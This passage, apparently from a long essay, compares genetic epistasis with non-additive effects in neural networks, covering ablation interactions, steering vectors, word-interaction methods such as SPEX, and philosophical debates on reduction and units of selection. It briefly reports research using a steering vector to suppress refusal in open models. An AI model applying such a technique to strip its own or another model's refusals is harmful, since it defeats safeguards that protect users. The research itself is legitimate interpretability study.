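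p = 1/(1 + e^(−d))

Suppose two components each add exactly 2 to d, whatever the other does. Their interaction in logits is always zero, but their interaction in probability depends on the starting point:

| d with neither, one and both | Probability with neither, one and both | Interaction in probability |
|---|---|---|
| −4, −2, 0 | 0.02, 0.12, 0.50 | +0.28 |
| −2, 0, 2 | 0.12, 0.50, 0.88 | 0 |
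| 0, 2, 4 | 0.50, 0.88, 0.98 | −0.28 |

A researcher who recorded probabilities could conclude that the components reinforce each other on one prompt, act independently on another and duplicate each other on a third. Ahmad and colleagues use raw logits partly because an effect measured in probabilities would depend on every other word in the vocabulary. Effects measured in logits may not add either, as the GPT-2 results show, because the network has many nonlinear steps before its output.

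Training loss, usually the negative logarithm of the probability of the right answer, can exaggerate an interaction even more. Suppose d starts at 6 and each of two ablations lowers it by 4. The loss rises from 0.002 to 0.127 after either ablation and to 2.127 after both. The interaction is 1.88, even though the ablations' effects on the logits add exactly. The DNABERT-2 pair has a similar pattern, with two tiny separate effects and a joint effect of 2.04. That figure is an average over many stretches of DNA, so it does not establish that the curve of the loss function is responsible, but the loss alone cannot rule that out.

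Some interactions are too irregular for this explanation. Tzanakakis and colleagues also ablated rows in one layer of SmolLM2-1.7B, a small language model trained on text:

| Rows ablated | Increase in loss | Sum of the separate increases |
|---|---|---|
| r227 | 698.9% | – |
| r161 | 287.2% | – |
| r749 | 2.2% | – |
| r227 and r161 | 866.6% | 986.1% |
| r227 and r749 | 772.9% | 701.1% |
| r161 and r749 | 2.1% | 289.4% |

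Ablating r749 slightly harms the intact network but almost completely reverses the damage from ablating r161. The researchers suspected a programming error, so they repeated the measurements with separately written code and got the same values. This is another case of sign epistasis, so no increasing transformation of the loss can make the two effects add. Ablating r749 also worsens the damage from ablating r227, so its effect depends on which other row is missing, even within one layer.

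## Steering and feature interactions in neural networks

Steering leaves every component in place and adds a direction to the activations. There is more reason to expect additive effects here than with ablation, because of an idea called the linear representation hypothesis. On this hypothesis, a network represents a concept as a direction in its activation space, and the strength of the concept as the distance along that direction. An activation h can then be written as

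h = b + s₁v₁ + s₂v₂ + …

where b is a baseline, each v is the direction for one concept and each s is that concept's strength. If the directions are independent, adding λv₁ raises s₁ by λ and changes nothing else. This is an additive model of the activation, with concepts in place of loci.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) cites work that found such directions for truthfulness, sentiment and refusal. Researchers usually find a direction by recording activations on examples with and without a behaviour, then subtracting one average from the other. To steer the model, they add some multiple of the difference to the residual stream at one layer.

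Steering with a single vector often works. In *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) steered four open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, using one vector to change the language of the answers, one to shorten them and one to suppress refusal. Each vector was reliable on its own, but only at a suitable layer and strength. The language vector worked best in earlier layers and almost never worked in the latest layer they tried.

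### Why one vector has many effects

The hypothesis describes activations, but researchers measure outputs, which the later layers compute from those activations. This resembles global epistasis, where the effects of mutations add on a hidden scale and a curve converts the total into a trait. In a network, the hidden quantity has thousands of dimensions, and many layers take the place of the curve.

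Let f(h) be the measured output, such as the difference between two logits. Adding the vector v with strength λ changes it by

f(h + λv) − f(h) ≈ λ∇f(h)·v + ½λ²vᵀHv

Here ∇f(h) is the gradient, which lists how fast the output changes with each activation, and H is again the matrix of second derivatives. If λ is small, the first term dominates. The vector v is the same for every prompt, but the gradient depends on h, which depends on the prompt. The effect is therefore the same for every prompt only if the later layers respond linearly.

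Now add a second vector w with strength μ. The difference between the joint effect and the sum of the separate effects is

f(h + λv + μw) − f(h + λv) − f(h + μw) + f(h) ≈ λμvᵀHw

The left side is the formula for functional epistasis, and the right side has the same form as the interaction term in patching. The curvature also explains why a steering vector's effect varies between prompts. If a new prompt shifts the activation by δ, the effect of v changes by about λδᵀHv, just as it would if δ came from a second steering vector.

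Suppose, for example, that a network represents two concepts perfectly linearly, with strengths a and b, and that its output is a + 2ab. A steering vector raises a from 1 to 2 on three prompts that differ in b:

| b | Output before steering | Output after steering | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6 | +3 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | +1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 |

The vector makes the same change to the activation each time, but its effect on the output triples on one prompt and reverses on another. If a second vector raises b by 1, applying both vectors always changes the output by 2 more than the sum of their separate effects. This happens even if the vectors are at right angles.

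Doubling the strength of two steering vectors doubles their first-order effects but quadruples their interaction. Crow's argument that small genetic effects nearly add therefore applies to weak steering, but it may not apply to vectors strong enough to change the text visibly.

### Effects that reverse

Early demonstrations of steering mostly reported average effects. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) measured the effect on individual inputs. They used 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions, most of them about a single trait or behaviour, and two chat models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-14B. For each question, they subtracted the logit of the other answer from the logit of the answer that showed the behaviour. They did this at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the results. A negative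 slope means that the vector had the opposite of its intended effect on that question.

The slopes varied widely within every dataset, and in several datasets they were negative for almost half the questions. Some datasets had two separate clusters of slopes. Part of the variation came from the labels on the answers. A vector might work better when the intended answer was labelled A rather than B, or "Yes" rather than "No", even though Tan and colleagues had balanced the labels in the examples they used to build it.

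Suppose a steering vector changes the logit difference by +2 when the intended answer is A and by −1 when it is B. With equal numbers of each, the average is +0.5, which is not the vector's effect on any question. The intended answer acts like an allele at a second locus. Balancing the answers sets the frequency of each to one half but doesn't remove the interaction.

In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested seven ways of building steering vectors on 36 datasets, using the same Llama model. All seven had a positive effect on average, but about a third of the answers moved in the wrong direction. That proportion ranged from 3 per cent in the most reliable dataset to 50 per cent in the least reliable.

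Behaviours were easier to steer when the activation differences on individual examples pointed more closely in the same direction as their average, and when that direction better separated examples with the behaviour from those without it. Braun and colleagues conclude that steering is unreliable when a behaviour has no coherent direction. In the later thesis, Braun argues that a single vector is too simple for behaviours that the network represents nonlinearly.

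If so, the linear representation hypothesis is false for those behaviours. But under the steering formula, the later layers may also respond differently to a perfectly coherent direction depending on the prompt. The correlations support the first explanation but don't rule out the second. Comparing the gradient along the vector on prompts where steering worked and prompts where its effect reversed would help separate the two.

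Another of the 2025 results casts some doubt on the idea that each behaviour has one direction. Vectors built from the same examples with different prompts performed about equally well, but the cosine of the angle between them ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. A cosine of 1 means that two vectors point the same way, and 0 means that they are at right angles.

Newer models show similar variation. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, built steering vectors for 36 features of writing style in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The vectors for formal tone and rhetorical questions worked well in both models, while those for rhyme and screenplay format worked poorly in both. The emoji vector worked very well in Qwen but not in Llama.

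The vectors came from answers to short questions, such as what makes a good cup of coffee. With the same vectors applied to summaries and emails, many styles became weaker, but the tweet style became much stronger. Geneticists would describe this pattern as non-parallel norms of reaction.

Some directions have consistent effects. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, took directions from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild activations from a few directions at a time. They steered Gemma 3 4B with each direction on 12 prompts, which asked about the assistant itself, gave the model a role to play or requested a story. They set the strength at twice the direction's highest activation in their data, well outside its usual range, to make the effects easy to judge.

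The researchers then kept only directions whose effect appeared in at least 10 of 12 outputs in two or more of six groups, defined by the type of prompt and whether they added or subtracted the direction. Because they selected for consistency, the study can't show what proportion of directions are reliable. Even some of the directions they kept depended on timing. Three directions in an early layer could make a model that was already playing a role step out of it and respond as the assistant, but only if the researchers steered the model while it was processing part of a new message from the user.

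### Several vectors at once

Attempts to combine steering vectors have had mixed results. According to *SYNC*'s (2026) review of earlier work, adding each vector at a different layer works better than merging them into one, because the behaviours disturb one another's activations less.

Some of the interference comes from overlap between the vectors, which is different from interaction. *ORBIT* (2026) measured a cosine of −0.45 between the directions for concise and expert writing at one layer, and 0.46 between those for casual and empathetic writing. If each vector has a length of 1, adding the first pair moves the activation only 0.55 along each direction, and adding the second pair moves it 1.46.

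Adding the concise vector after the expert vector may reduce expertise even though their effects on the activation are additive. The concise vector alone moves the activation by −0.45 along the expert direction, so the two vectors together move it by 1 − 0.45 = 0.55. The concise vector affects two traits, as many genes do. To detect an interaction, a researcher needs to measure expertise with neither vector, with each alone, and with both.

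Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues made the strongest case for simple addition. They chose the best layer and strength for each vector separately, then applied two vectors in the same run. Both attributes appeared together, and combinations of three partly succeeded. The vectors were roughly at right angles, and combinations became less reliable where they overlapped more, as the language and conciseness vectors did in later layers. Overlap and badly chosen layers may explain some of the earlier failures.

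The test measured whether the model showed all the intended attributes and still gave a relevant answer. It combined the scores with a harmonic mean, which is low if any one score is low. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary mean of 0.5 but a harmonic mean of 0.18. This is sensible for someone who wants short answers in German, but it is less strict than a test of additivity. If a brevity vector shortened answers by 60 per cent alone and by 40 per cent alongside the language vector, both attributes would appear even though the effects did not add.

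Subbiah and colleagues combined up to four style vectors using four methods. With every method, the styles became considerably weaker as the number of vectors increased. Some of this weakening would happen without any interaction, because one method averages the vectors after scaling each by its own strength, so each of four vectors contributes only a quarter of that amount. The styles also weakened when the vectors were added at different layers, which avoids this dilution. This is better evidence of interference, although overlap between the vectors could still be responsible.

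Erramilli's experiment on refusal came closer to a direct test of additivity. In that experiment, a calibrated sum predicted the effects of combined interventions very well.

### Interactions between words

Researchers can also look for interactions among a network's inputs, such as the words of a prompt. *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights* (Tsang, Cheng and Liu, 2017) defines a set of inputs as interacting if the output cannot be written as a sum of functions that each leave out at least one member of the set. In x₁x₂ + sin(x₂ + x₃ + x₄), for example, x₁ and x₂ interact, and so do x₂, x₃ and x₄.

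By this definition, a three-way interaction can exist only if all three pairs also interact. The earlier example of a trait that needs three alleles at once is consistent with this, even though all its pairwise terms were zero. Those terms described pairs in a genotype without the third allele. Any two of the alleles interact when the third is present, and the definition counts an interaction that occurs in any context.

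Tsang and colleagues show that interactions arise where inputs feed into the same nonlinear unit. Suppose a unit receives two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and outputs max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1). Its output is 1 if both inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. The bacteria that need two enzymes to digest a sugar follow the same pattern.

In a language model, researchers can measure such interactions by masking words and recording how the output changes. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, use the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". The table gives invented scores for how positive a model might judge the sentence to be:

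| Words present | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither "never" nor "fails" | +1 |
| "never" only | −2 |
| "fails" only | −3 |
| Both | +3 |

"Never" and "fails" each lower the sentiment score on their own, but each raises it when the other is present. This is reciprocal sign epistasis, with an interaction of +9. Methods that assign each word a single value give both words positive sentiment, which describes their contribution to this sentence but hides how each word's effect depends on the other.

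As in genetics, the number of combinations is the obstacle, because n words allow 2ⁿ of them. Earlier methods that listed every interaction could handle only about 20 inputs. SPEX handles about 1,000 by assuming that only a few interactions matter. It uses the Walsh–Hadamard transform, which also gives the averaged terms for epistasis, but finds the large terms without calculating the rest.

The method first chooses masks in a pattern that sorts all the possible terms into 256 groups and measures only the total for each group. If large terms are rare, many groups will contain only one large term. To identify it, the method repeats the measurements with some words reversed, masking those that were visible and showing those that were masked. Reversing a word flips the sign of every term that includes it and leaves the others unchanged. The method chooses which sets of words to reverse using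 an error-correcting code, which engineers use to recover messages from noisy signals. For 1,000 words, this takes about 50 reversals, compared with 1,000 if each word were tested separately. The method then subtracts each term it finds, which may leave another group with only one large term, and repeats the search.

With three groupings, this comes to roughly 40,000 model runs for 1,000 words, which is a lot of computation but far less than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ runs would take. On long inputs, the recovered terms predicted the effects of random masks up to 20 per cent better than methods that give each word a single score. Among 128 sentences from encyclopedia articles, the most important three-way interaction linked exactly the three sentences that people had marked as necessary to answer a question.

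The method can also help explain errors. Kang, Butler and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track. The model answered wrongly 92.1 per cent of the time. Scores for individual words attributed the error mainly to the two appearances of "trolley". SPEX found a harmful interaction between both appearances of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever", a combination typical of the original puzzle. The model may therefore have been responding to the familiar version.

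Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, cut the number of runs about tenfold by using another regularity. When they removed one word from each of the largest interactions, more than 80 per cent of the remaining sets were also among the largest. A search can therefore build large interactions from smaller ones. They fitted a set of decision trees to the model's outputs on masked inputs, then extracted the interactions from the trees. About 200 terms matched the accuracy of the full set on sentiment classification and image captioning.

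Part of this regularity may come from averaging over backgrounds. If an output requires two words together, each word will still show an effect on average, as each allele did in the digestion bacteria. The exception is an output that appears when exactly one of two words is present. The averaged single-word effects then cancel, so a search that starts with small terms has no effects to build on. Butler and colleagues acknowledge that their trees do worse on interactions that don't contain smaller ones.

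The averages also have the drawback that Poelwijk and colleagues noted for proteins. If every combination of words counts equally, a typical input is missing about half the sentence's words. Such text seldom occurs outside the experiment, and a negation in it has often lost the word it negates. The terms predict a model's output over all these fragments, but that is different from explaining its response to the complete sentence.

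Butler and colleagues applied the same method to attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B, setting heads to zero and measuring the model's accuracy on questions about American history. Interactions, especially between heads in the same layer, accounted for much more of the variation in accuracy in the last layers than in the first. Using the interactions to choose which heads to remove preserved more of the model's accuracy than using an additive model.

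### A linear map for each input

Some networks are exactly linear at any given input. Arcadia Science's *Equivalent linear mappings of deep networks are a promising path for biology* (2025) describes networks whose units either pass on their input or block it, and which add no constants of their own. For any one input, the pattern of passing and blocking is fixed, so the whole network reduces to a weighted sum:

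y(x) = J(x)·x

The weights in J(x) are the derivatives of the output with respect to each input. The sum equals the network's output exactly, apart from rounding.

But the weights depend on the input. A small network of this kind can compute the smaller of two positive numbers, which is also how inputs combine in the limiting-pathway model. For the inputs 3 and 6, the weights are 1 and 0, and the output is 3. For 8 and 6, the weights are 0 and 1, and the output is 6. Each set of weights is exact for the inputs it applies to, but applying the first set to 8 and 6 would give 8 instead of 6.

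The inputs interact through the switch from one map to the other. If both start at 3, raising the first to 8 does nothing, and neither does raising the second to 6, but doing both raises the output by 3. An additive model must have one set of effects that holds for every input, but here the effects depend on the input, and a researcher has to run the nonlinear network to learn which set applies. Arcadia Science accepts that the task becomes interpreting "a large collection of linear models".

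The collection is still useful because its average and spread correspond to familiar genetic quantities. Arcadia Science's *A quantitative-genetic decomposition of a neural network* (2025) uses 10,000 simulated haploid individuals with 64 loci and five traits. The additive share of the genetic variance ranged from 100 per cent for the first trait to 12 per cent for the fifth. The researchers trained a network to predict the traits, then calculated its weights for individuals outside the training set.

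If the two alleles at each locus are coded as −1 and 1, and locus i interacts only with locus j, the expected weight on locus i is

weight = βᵢ + βᵢⱼxⱼ

where βᵢ is the locus's own effect, βᵢⱼ is the interaction and xⱼ is the allele at the other locus. If p is the frequency of the allele coded 1 at locus j, the weight has a mean of βᵢ + βᵢⱼ(2p − 1) and a variance of 4p(1 − p)βᵢⱼ² across the population. With βᵢ = 1 and βᵢⱼ = 2, the results are:

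| Frequency p | Weight with each allele at the other locus | Mean weight | Variance of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 or 3 | 1.0 | 4.00 |
| 0.9 | −1 or 3 | 2.6 | 1.44 |

The mean corresponds to Fisher's average effect and changes with allele frequency in the same way. The variance shows that a locus interacts with another, even when the other locus is unknown.

In the simulation, where all frequencies were one half, the mean weights closely matched the true additive effects. The variances identified the interacting loci, and comparing weights between genotypes recovered the individual pairs. The estimated interactions were about 86 per cent of their true size, probably because the training procedure penalised large weights. The method still worked fairly well when the researchers added enough noise to reduce heritability to 25 per cent. However, the simulation did not include correlations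 between loci, which make interactions hard to identify in human data.

An additive model of 64 loci needs 65 numbers for each trait, while the maps for the 1,500 individuals in the test set contain 96,000. Averaging the maps shortens the description but discards the differences between individuals, which contain the interactions.

Arcadia's James Golden has extended the method to large language models, whose smoother units and attention make the map hold only at a single point. To obtain the map, a researcher must treat the nonlinear parts of the calculation as constants. The map reproduces the output for one prompt, but it cannot reliably predict the effect of even a small change to that prompt, because the change would also alter the parts held constant.

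## Whether non-additivity defeats reduction or only additive explanation

The effect of a gene or network component often depends on context. Some people take this to mean that an organism is more than the sum of its parts and cannot be explained by studying them. In *Holism, Individualism, and the Units of Selection*, the philosopher Elliott Sober (1980) distinguishes two meanings of "more than the sum of its parts". Holists mean that the properties each part has on its own do not determine the whole, because relations between the parts also matter, which Sober considers obviously true. Their opponents take the phrase to mean that even a full account of the parts and their relations would leave something out, which Sober agrees is false.

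Non-additivity supports only the holists' claim. In the interacting plant, each B allele adds 3 cm for every A allele present. This rule isn't a sum, but it gives the heights of all nine genotypes using only the alleles at two loci. Whether it counts as a reduction depends on what reduction requires.

### Four tests for a mere sum

The philosopher William Wimsatt (1997), in *Aggregativity*, calls a property aggregative if the whole really is nothing more than the sum of its parts, and emergent if it depends on how the parts are organised. An aggregative property has to pass four tests:

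| Test | What has to be true | A case that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrangement | Swapping parts makes no difference | The total gain of amplifiers wired partly side by side |
| Size | Adding or removing parts changes only the amount of the property | Fitness, because changing the size of a genome is almost always very harmful |
| Regrouping | Taking the system apart and reassembling the pieces in other groups makes no difference | An amplifier cut up at random, because half a capacitor does not work like a capacitor |
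| Linearity | The parts neither help nor hinder one another | Oxygen transport by haemoglobin, whose four subunits work better together than separately |

Suppose three ideal amplifiers multiply a signal by 2, 3 and 4. Connected in series, they multiply it by 24 in any order. If the first two are connected in parallel and the third amplifies the sum of their outputs, the signal is multiplied by (2 + 3) × 4 = 20. Swapping the first and third changes this to (4 + 3) × 2 = 14, so the result depends on which amplifier comes last.

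Mass meets all four of Wimsatt's conditions for practical purposes, but few other properties do. Even volume fails, because salt and water take up less space mixed than apart. Epistasis violates the linearity condition, though Wimsatt applies that condition less strictly than an additive model requires. He counts the gains of amplifiers in series as linear, even though they multiply, because their logarithms add. By the same reasoning, mutations that each multiply growth by a fixed factor would meet the condition.

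For Wimsatt, a reductive explanation shows how a property results from the parts and their interactions, so failing the tests does not rule one out. One of his examples is an electronic oscillator made from a coil, a capacitor and a resistor. None of them oscillates alone, and they have to form a closed circuit. If the resistance is small, the frequency is close to

f = 1/(2π√(LC))

where L is the inductance of the coil and C is the capacitance. Doubling C lowers the frequency by 29 per cent. This is a drop of 293 hertz in a circuit that starts at 1,000 hertz, but only 29 hertz in one that starts at 100. The capacitor has no fixed effect in hertz, yet the formula explains the frequency entirely from the components and their arrangement.

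Additive effects can also depend on a great deal of organisation. Several genes may each add a fixed amount of pigment to an eye, but only if many other genes have enabled the eye to develop. Wimsatt similarly argues that a computer's ability to add does not make it a mere aggregate. An additive model that fits well is therefore weak evidence that the underlying system is simple.

Whether a property looks aggregative also depends on how an investigator divides the system. Suppose one population has only AB and ab chromosomes in equal numbers, and another has equal numbers of AB, Ab, aB and ab. If the two loci sit very close together, the first population will produce almost no Ab or aB eggs and sperm. Chromosome frequencies predict this difference, but allele frequencies don't, because they are the same in both populations. Some interactions may therefore indicate that an investigator has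 chosen the wrong parts. Wimsatt warns that researchers also commonly make the opposite mistake of looking for a division that makes effects nearly add, then forgetting the special conditions under which it works.

Better parts may not always exist. Wimsatt borrows the ecologist Richard Levins's distinction between composed and evolved systems. An engineer can fully describe the parts of a composed system, such as a circuit, in isolation. Evolved systems, such as organisms, have parts that developed together and may not be clearly separable. A trained neural network probably resembles an evolved system, since training adjusts all its components at once.

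### The sickle-cell allele

The same question arises in evolutionary theory, where biologists disagree about whether natural selection acts on genes, organisms or groups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* separates four questions that participants often combine. In the dispute over genic selection, everyone agrees that genes get copied, but they disagree about whether an allele's own effect on survival and reproduction explains why it spreads.

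The usual test case is the allele for sickle-cell anaemia. Where malaria is common, people with one sickle allele and one ordinary allele have some protection against it. People with two ordinary alleles lack that protection, and people with two sickle alleles have severe anaemia. Suppose the fitnesses of these three genotypes are 1, 0.9 and 0.2. With random mating, the average fitness of each allele depends on how common the sickle allele is:

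| Frequency of the sickle allele | Average fitness of the ordinary allele | Average fitness of the sickle allele | Additive share of the genetic variance in fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.901 | 0.992 | 67% |
| 11.1% | 0.911 | 0.911 | 0% |
| 30% | 0.930 | 0.760 | 25% |

These averages correctly predict that the sickle allele will spread when rare, decline when common and settle at 11.1 per cent. But in 1982, Sober and Richard Lewontin argued that the averages are artifacts, because genotypes cause people to live or die and biologists calculate the allele fitnesses afterwards by averaging. At 11.1 per cent, the two averages are equal, as if there were no selection, even though malaria and anaemia still kill people. Sober connected this argument to the general principle that a cause must raise the chance of its effect in at least one background and lower it in none. The sickle allele fails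 this test because it improves survival when paired with an ordinary allele but reduces it when paired with another sickle allele.

Kim Sterelny and Philip Kitcher replied in 1988 that the other allele can count as part of a gene's environment. When the other allele is ordinary, the sickle allele has a fitness of 1 and the ordinary allele 0.9. When it is a sickle allele, their fitnesses are 0.2 and 1. Biologists already reason this way about organisms. A dark moth may survive better on sooty trees and worse on pale ones, and biologists still accept that selection acts on moths. Sterelny and Kitcher thought that describing selection in terms of genes and describing it in terms of genotypes could both be correct.

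Their reply succeeds in keeping the gene as a cause, since it uses the same fitnesses as the genotype model. But it doesn't make additive explanation work, because it must assign each allele a separate effect in every genetic environment. Ten other loci with two alleles each give 59,049 such environments. Unlike sooty trees, some of these environments become more or less common because of selection on the allele.

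### A statistical test for the unit of selection

In 1981, Wimsatt proposed using additivity to find the unit of selection: a kind of entity is a unit if differences between its members account for additive variance in fitness that is not additive at any lower level. Elisabeth Lloyd developed the idea in *Evaluation of Evidence in Group Selection Debates* (1986). At a sickle-allele frequency of 11.1 per cent, for example, none of the variance is additive among alleles, so the criterion favours the genotype.

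Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Additivity and the Units of Selection*, explains that additivity seemed promising because, by Fisher's theorem about natural selection, the rate of evolution is proportional to the additive variance in fitness. A search for units of selection might reasonably begin there. But he argues that the additivity criterion is ambiguous and that no interpretation of it is acceptable. In the sickle-cell example, two thirds of the variance is additive among alleles at a frequency of 1 per cent. The genotype therefore qualifies as a higher unit if the criterion requires only some variance that is not additive among alleles, but not if it requires that alleles contribute no additive variance.

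Sober objected that a pattern of variance cannot identify a cause. Suppose that some groups contain only tall animals and others only short ones, and that the tall animals survive better. Predators may be catching short individuals or avoiding groups with a high average height. The fitness figures are identical in both cases, and the variance is additive among individuals, so the criterion picks out the individual even if the group's average is what matters. Wimsatt replies that Sober ignores how scientists use the criterion, that one proposed counterexample tests only one of its two conditions, and that Sober's own analysis fails in the same cases. Even so, only an experiment that mixed the tall and short groups could show which explanation is right.

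Sahotra Sarkar argued in *The Selection of Alleles and the Additivity of Variance* (1994) that, in almost all models of selection, Lloyd's version of the criterion cannot allow for cases in which genes are not the unit. This is a problem for the criterion because heterozygote advantage is one of the clearest cases for a unit larger than the gene. In the sickle-cell example, the additive share among alleles is zero only at exactly 11.1 per cent, and even a small departure makes some of the variance additive. Wimsatt later called Sarkar's critique compelling but still considered the criterion useful in most situations. He also stressed that additive models do not make fitness an aggregative property of genes.

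The criterion is least convincing where it relies on the additive share of variance as a fact about causes, because that share changes with allele frequencies and the scale of measurement even when the genes act in the same way.

### Stability as a matter of degree

The philosopher James Woodward offers a way to describe context dependence without deciding whether an allele is "really" a cause. He holds that X causes Y if changing X by intervention would change Y in at least some background conditions. He separately considers how stable the relationship is, meaning how far it continues to hold when those conditions change. The link between a stretch of DNA and the order of amino acids in a protein is fairly stable, while the link between a gene and a complex behaviour is usually much less so.

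Sober's rule that a cause must never lower the chance of its effect sets a strict threshold. Woodward's approach instead lets an investigator report several claims with different degrees of stability. The protein mutation H372A changed binding in all four backgrounds that researchers tested, but weakened it in only two, and by 2.05 kcal/mol in only one. "H372A affects binding" is therefore more stable than "H372A weakens binding", but less informative.

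On this view, "the sickle allele raises fitness" is an unstable claim, because it is false when the other allele is also sickle or where there is no malaria. Specifying that the other allele is ordinary and that malaria is common makes the claim much more stable. In the sickle-cell dispute, Sober and Lewontin were right to distrust the unqualified claim, and Sterelny and Kitcher were right that the qualified one is still about a gene.

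Adding conditions to a claim makes it more stable but narrower. If investigators had to name the allele at every other locus, they would have a list of genotypes instead of an explanation. Stability also depends on which genetic backgrounds are considered. Genotypes common in nature matter more to a doctor or a breeder, while combinations that occur only in a laboratory may reveal more about how the parts work together.

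### Ordering a pathway with double mutants

Geneticists have long used interactions to work out mechanisms. Bateson's gray mice get their color from hairs with dark and yellow bands. Disabling the gene *agouti* turns such a mouse black, and disabling another gene, *Mc1r*, turns it yellow. These results alone fit at least two mechanisms. The *Mc1r* product might switch on dark pigment, with the agouti protein intermittently blocking it. Or the agouti protein might produce the yellow, with the *Mc1r* product suppressing it.

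| Genes that work | First mechanism: agouti blocks MC1R | Second mechanism: MC1R restrains agouti | Actual coat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Banded | Banded | Banded |
| *Mc1r* only | Black | Black | Black |
| *agouti* only | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow |
| Neither | Yellow | Black | Yellow |

Only the double mutant distinguishes the two mechanisms. Its coat is yellow, so *agouti* has no effect without *Mc1r*, which places *Mc1r* later in the pathway. If yellow scores 0, banded 1 and black 2, an additive model predicts a score of 2 + 0 − 1 = 1 for the double mutant, which is a banded coat. The first mechanism gives an interaction of −1 and the second gives +1, so the direction of the departure from additivity shows the order of the genes.

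Breeders can see the same masking in an ordinary cross. If both parents carry one working and one disabled copy of each gene, the expected ratio of banded, black and yellow offspring is 9:3:4. Without masking, the double mutants would form a fourth group and the ratio would be 9:3:3:1. Biochemists later confirmed the order directly by showing that the agouti protein blocks MC1R, a receptor on pigment cells.

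A mechanist can reply that non-additivity does not defeat reduction. Disabling *agouti* has a large effect in one genetic background and none in another, but one rule about the receptor covers all four genotypes. This reply depends on having a plausible set of mechanisms to compare. In a chain of enzymes, each converting the product of the one before, the earlier mutation masks the later one, whereas a receptor mutation masks *agouti*, which acts before it. The enzyme pattern arises because a double mutant accumulates the substrate of the earliest blocked step. Someone who did not know which kind of pathway they were studying could infer the wrong gene order.

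The method also works best when mutations disable genes completely. In 2007, Cynthia Steiner and colleagues studied the same two genes in dark forest mice and pale beach mice and found the opposite pattern of interaction from the standard cross. This is probably because the beach mice carry an *Mc1r* allele that still partly works, so the agouti protein can still block its product. An interaction found between two particular alleles may therefore differ for other alleles at the same loci.

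### Interaction terms as diagnostics in networks

Vaidyanathan and colleagues suggest using interactions in neural networks in much the same way. They argue that researchers should not try to eliminate interaction terms from patching experiments, because the terms contain information about what components do. In the GPT-2 circuit that completes sentences with the right name, they found three patterns:

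| Head's effect without the rest of the circuit | Interaction with the rest of the network | Suggested role |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Negative | Does work that other heads can also do |
| Near zero | Positive | Helps only when certain other heads are active |
| Negative | Positive | Favours the wrong name, though other heads partly offset the harm |

One group of heads helps to detect the repeated name, and another uses that information to steer the model away from that name. In all 36 pairs with one head from each group, ablating either head made the other less effective, as expected if the groups work in sequence, like *agouti* and *Mc1r*. But the interaction is the same number whichever head comes first, so researchers can't infer the order from it. They know the order because later layers receive the output of earlier ones.

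A head's negative interaction with the whole network does not identify which other components do the same work. The three backup heads whose effects hardly changed when the researchers ablated the name movers all had negative interactions, which could be mistaken for evidence that they duplicated the name movers' work.

The circuit was also an unusually favourable test, because earlier researchers had already sorted its heads into groups with distinct functions. Vaidyanathan and colleagues caution that the components of other models, or those used in other tasks, may not separate so clearly. If many components share several functions, each interaction term will mix several relationships and be hard to interpret. Double mutants would be hard to interpret for the same reason if every gene took part in every pathway.

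### When there are too many combinations

Testing interactions soon becomes expensive. GPT-2 small has only 144 attention heads, and the number of runs needed for each pair of prompts grows as follows:

| What the researcher measures | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| Each head's interaction with the rest of the network | 290 |
| Interactions between all pairs of heads | 10,441 |
| Interactions among all pairs and groups of three | 497,785 |
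| Every possible combination | About 2 × 10⁴³ |

The first two methods are practical, but they can miss a component that matters only after several others have failed. Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that the only methods guaranteed to account for every interaction are infeasible for current models.

Population genetics has a similar problem. Wimsatt adapts a table from Lewontin that counts how many quantities a biologist must track to predict evolution at one locus. With ten loci and two alleles at each, the numbers are:

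| Simplifying assumptions | Quantities to track |
|---|---|
| None | 524,799 |
| Random mating | 1,023 |
| Random mating, and alleles at different loci combine by chance | 10 |
| Both of these, and additive effects on fitness | 1 |

Each assumption makes the theory far easier to use, which Wimsatt sees as a source of bias. Scientists naturally begin with the simplest model, and may come to treat its assumptions as findings. However, assuming additivity does shorten the description, and anyone who rejects it has to find another way to do that.

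A mechanism can sometimes explain a non-additive trait simply in terms of its parts. Suppose a trait appears if and only if an organism has all ten of a set of alleles. If effects are averaged over genetic backgrounds, all 1,024 terms in the model are nonzero, so a table of interactions makes the trait look very complicated, even though that one rule describes it completely. The number of interaction terms is therefore a poor measure of how hard a system is to explain by its parts.

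But an investigator has to discover the rule first, and how hard that is depends greatly on the starting genotype, as it did with the digestion bacteria. Ten single deletions would reveal the rule in an organism with all ten alleles, but an investigator who started with an organism that had none would see no effect until all ten had been added. Knowing where to start can therefore matter more than the number of tests.

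Even if the interactions follow no short rule, the parts and their arrangement still determine the outcome, so reduction survives in Sober's sense. But the explanation would then be a table listing every possible observation, and nobody could fill it in for 144 heads. The researchers who found the backup heads in GPT-2 avoided an exhaustive search because they already suspected which heads did the same job. Vaidyanathan and colleagues think interaction terms can help narrow the search in other networks, but do not expect these terms to replace it.
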